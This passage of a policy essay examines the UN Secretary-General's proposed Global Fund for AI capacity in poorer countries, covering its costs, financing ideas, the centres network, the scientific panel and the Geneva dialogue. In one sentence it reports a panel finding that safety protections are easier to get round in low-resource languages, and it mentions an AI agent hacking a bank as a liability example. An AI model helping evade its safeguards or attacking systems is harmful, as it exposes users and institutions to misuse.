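| 4. AI developers | Ability to train large models | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0, and on tier 1 where appropriate. It would try to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, after which development banks should be more willing to lend to them. To reach tier 1, a country would need what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This means a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and participation in international cooperation. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

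The cassava start-up would benefit indirectly. The ministry in the eastern country might at last employ someone who can read its test results, and a new national AI centre might have a computer that can run the app's model on local photographs.

Guterres did not say how many chips or trained people the minimum would require, so it is hard to check whether his budget would cover it. He also expected the minimum to be about the same size everywhere at first. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, can't need as many trained officials as Ethiopia, with more than 100 million, though a small office with a few engineers could be about the same size in both.

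He proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are landlocked, small islands or among the least developed countries. Divided equally among them, $1 billion would give each country about $11 million, and $3 billion about $33 million. The larger share is less than half of what the company mentioned in the final report paid to rent chips for one training run. It could pay for a centre, some staff and modest computing power, but hardly for a national electricity grid as well. Some of the 92 need the money less than others. Kazakhstan, for example, counts as vulnerable because it is landlocked, but it already has an AI centre to offer to an international network. Dividing the money among fewer countries would give each a larger share.

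Spread over two to four years, Guterres's total works out at between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, which is only a little more ambitious than the Advisory Body's figure of $350 million to $1 billion a year.

A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, recipients' representatives and others would run the fund. Independent technical panels would judge the proposals, and smaller donors and civil society would have an advisory group. The fund would publish its decisions and close once it had met its goals. It might also release money only when a country reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, so the method can work on a large scale. But a government that misses a milestone because of a power failure may most need the next payment.

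### Finding the money

Guterres expected governments and philanthropies to provide the core of the fund. He also suggested that large technology platforms might donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions, or between one and five cents on a $100 purchase. To raise $1 billion, the companies would need $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one. If the transactions were simply their sales, raising that amount in a year would take five companies with annual revenue of $400 billion each at the higher rate, or 25 such companies at the lower rate.

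The difficulty is getting technology companies to agree. Guterres compared the idea to the airline ticket charge that helps finance Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, raising $1 billion would take between seven and eight years. Passengers must pay the charge in countries that have it, but a technology company could stop donating at any time.

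He also suggested bonds like those that finance Gavi. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by the pledges, and Gavi gets the money at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Guterres thought AI bonds would suit data centres in particular. I doubt it, since donors would still be paying for the chips long after they were obsolete. Training or grid connections would last longer. Creditors could also cancel some of a country's debt if its government spent the same amount on AI capacity.

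Two further proposals would need much less money. One was a platform where funders could agree on goals, compare plans every quarter and avoid paying for the same thing twice. It would already have had plans to coordinate, such as the $60 billion AI fund that an African summit resolved to create in early 2025. Guterres noted that several announcements of this kind came without a clear source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

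The other was a service to match gifts in kind, such as computing credits or courses, with countries that ask for them. Companies would offer their services cheaply in exchange for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". This incentive is the same customer lock-in that makes donated computing time risky. As evidence that such help works, Guterres cited a German course for officials, saying that over 87 per cent of its graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". That claim is hard to take literally, because governments normally implement national strategies, rather than individual officials.

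### The fund is still a proposal, but the network exists

In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, the top of his range, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In the speech text published by the United Nations, he said that the sum was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue and that the General Assembly had "encouraged" him. This encouragement falls short of a decision to set up the fund and does not oblige any government to pay.

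In July, a year after A/79/966, Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). On 23 November, UN News still described the fund as something he "has proposed", in a story reprinted as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). It is not established that the Assembly has decided to create the fund or that anyone has pledged or paid money towards it. An unannounced pledge is possible, but Guterres would have had good reason to announce one. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may have other priorities.

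The network has done better. In A/79/966, Guterres invited countries to set up centres for exchange and cooperation and to offer them to a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya did so and recruited other governments, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists the 14 countries in the network by February 2026, including six in Africa as well as Brazil, China, India, Slovakia and Vietnam. The centres formally established the network in Geneva on 5 July, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026), and by 17 July more than 20 countries had nominated centres.

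There is less evidence of what the centres do together. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the member countries praised the network's progress, but they are not neutral judges. Digital Watch also reported that a Saudi programme had trained over 6,000 women from 86 countries, 89 per cent of whom completed the course. That is a real service, but it is one country's programme rather than the network's. The Advisory Body had wanted centres to be able to find computing time for start-ups elsewhere in the network, but no such exchange is known to be running.

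### What the panel and the Geneva dialogue added

The General Assembly was quicker to adopt the Advisory Body's cheaper ideas. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all states. Neither has a budget for helping countries build AI.

In its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that countries would not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills, governance and cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the compute behind the leading AI systems. A $3 billion fund would not visibly change that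 share, which is why its supporters talk about a minimum level of access.

The panel was more encouraging in November. In a brief summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, it concluded that countries don't have to develop the most advanced models, and that AI designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture has already brought documented benefits, which is encouraging for apps like the cassava app. But the panel found that many models perform much worse in languages with little training data, and that users can get round safety protections more easily in some of these languages. A country could find out where a model fails by using tests written with native speakers.

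The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that governments prioritised capacity-building in consultations beforehand, while most other groups prioritised safety.

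The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, described four areas of emerging agreement. One was that AI could do much for development provided "that capacity, not access alone, is built", in the words of the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills require "sustained investment", though the co-chairs did not say who should provide it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings.

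In Geneva, the UN also launched an AI Resource Hub, a single place to find the tools its agencies already offer. Richardson (2026), in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, reported that the UN had mapped 508 tools in use, many of them hard to find and some of them duplicates. That partly vindicates the American objection of 2024, since UN agencies were already doing a good deal. A directory may help a ministry sooner than a new institution would, but it can't pay for computers.

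### Why governments disagree

The United States still opposes global governance of AI, but not the spread of AI. At Geneva, the American delegate Katy Strickland argued for wide adoption and for policies that build infrastructure and support workers. According to Richardson, Strickland wanted industry to be a full partner because companies often understand AI development better than governments do. In September 2026, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

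The American argument about expertise is reasonable, and the Advisory Body also wanted companies involved, but it is more convincing on who should write a testing standard than on who should pay for a computer in a country with few customers. The United States also has a commercial alternative, a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, which President Trump set up by executive order in July 2025. Governments that can afford a package may prefer to buy one, but most countries in tier 0 can't.

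China also has its own channel, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Mills reported that it started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. A poor country may gain from having several suppliers to choose from, although each will probably favour its own technology.

Developing countries broadly want more capacity, but they give different reasons. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected their statements from the General Assembly in September in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the proposed fund and pointed to the cobalt it supplies for AI infrastructure. South Africa also cited its minerals and asked for more processing and technology at home. Both argued that Africa already contributes to AI and should get more than the price of the ore. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable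 access.

Others worried more about being held back. Nigeria's vice-president refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia", and Pakistan warned that slowing down advanced AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". India defended every nation's right to develop its own models. These governments would probably welcome help from the fund unless it came with conditions on what they could build.

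### Where each part stands

| Element | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Adopted in 2025 and operating |
| Network of centres | Established in July 2026, with little evidence of shared services |
| Global Fund for AI | Announced, with a $3 billion target but no established pledge |
| Funders' platform and matching of gifts | Proposed in 2025 |
| Standards exchange | Partly operating |
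| Data framework | Under discussion |
| Legal liability | No common rules, and open disagreement |
| Cross-border testing | Calls for common approaches |

The standards exchange needed little new money, because the organisations that would run it already existed. ITU and the two other main standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, opened an online AI Standards Exchange Database in July 2025 and held a joint summit in Seoul that December. The cassava founders can now search for a relevant standard, but they still can't make a ministry accept a test result.

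On data, states used the Compact to request a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. It is to report by the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. Agreement may be difficult. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants the fund established but also wants governments to treat training data as "a sovereign resource" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). That could stop foreign companies from taking a country's data for nothing, but it could also stop the eastern country's researchers from sharing their cassava photographs with a start-up in a neighbouring country, unless the rules made an exception for neighbours or small firms.

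Guterres proposed nothing on liability or cross-border testing in A/79/966. Testing has since returned to the agenda, mainly because governments fear the most advanced models. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for talks on a risk management framework with common approaches to testing and help for every country in applying them. He wanted it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips. A laboratory that learned to test large models could also test a crop app, but nobody at the summit is reported to have proposed that ministries accept each other's test results.

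Even the countries that the fourth function was meant to help disagree about liability for AI agents. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a local bank, allAfrica reported. Two months earlier, President Javier Milei had told the General Assembly that Argentina would offer limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. If neighbouring countries made those two choices, founders working in both would need a different contract and insurance policy in each.
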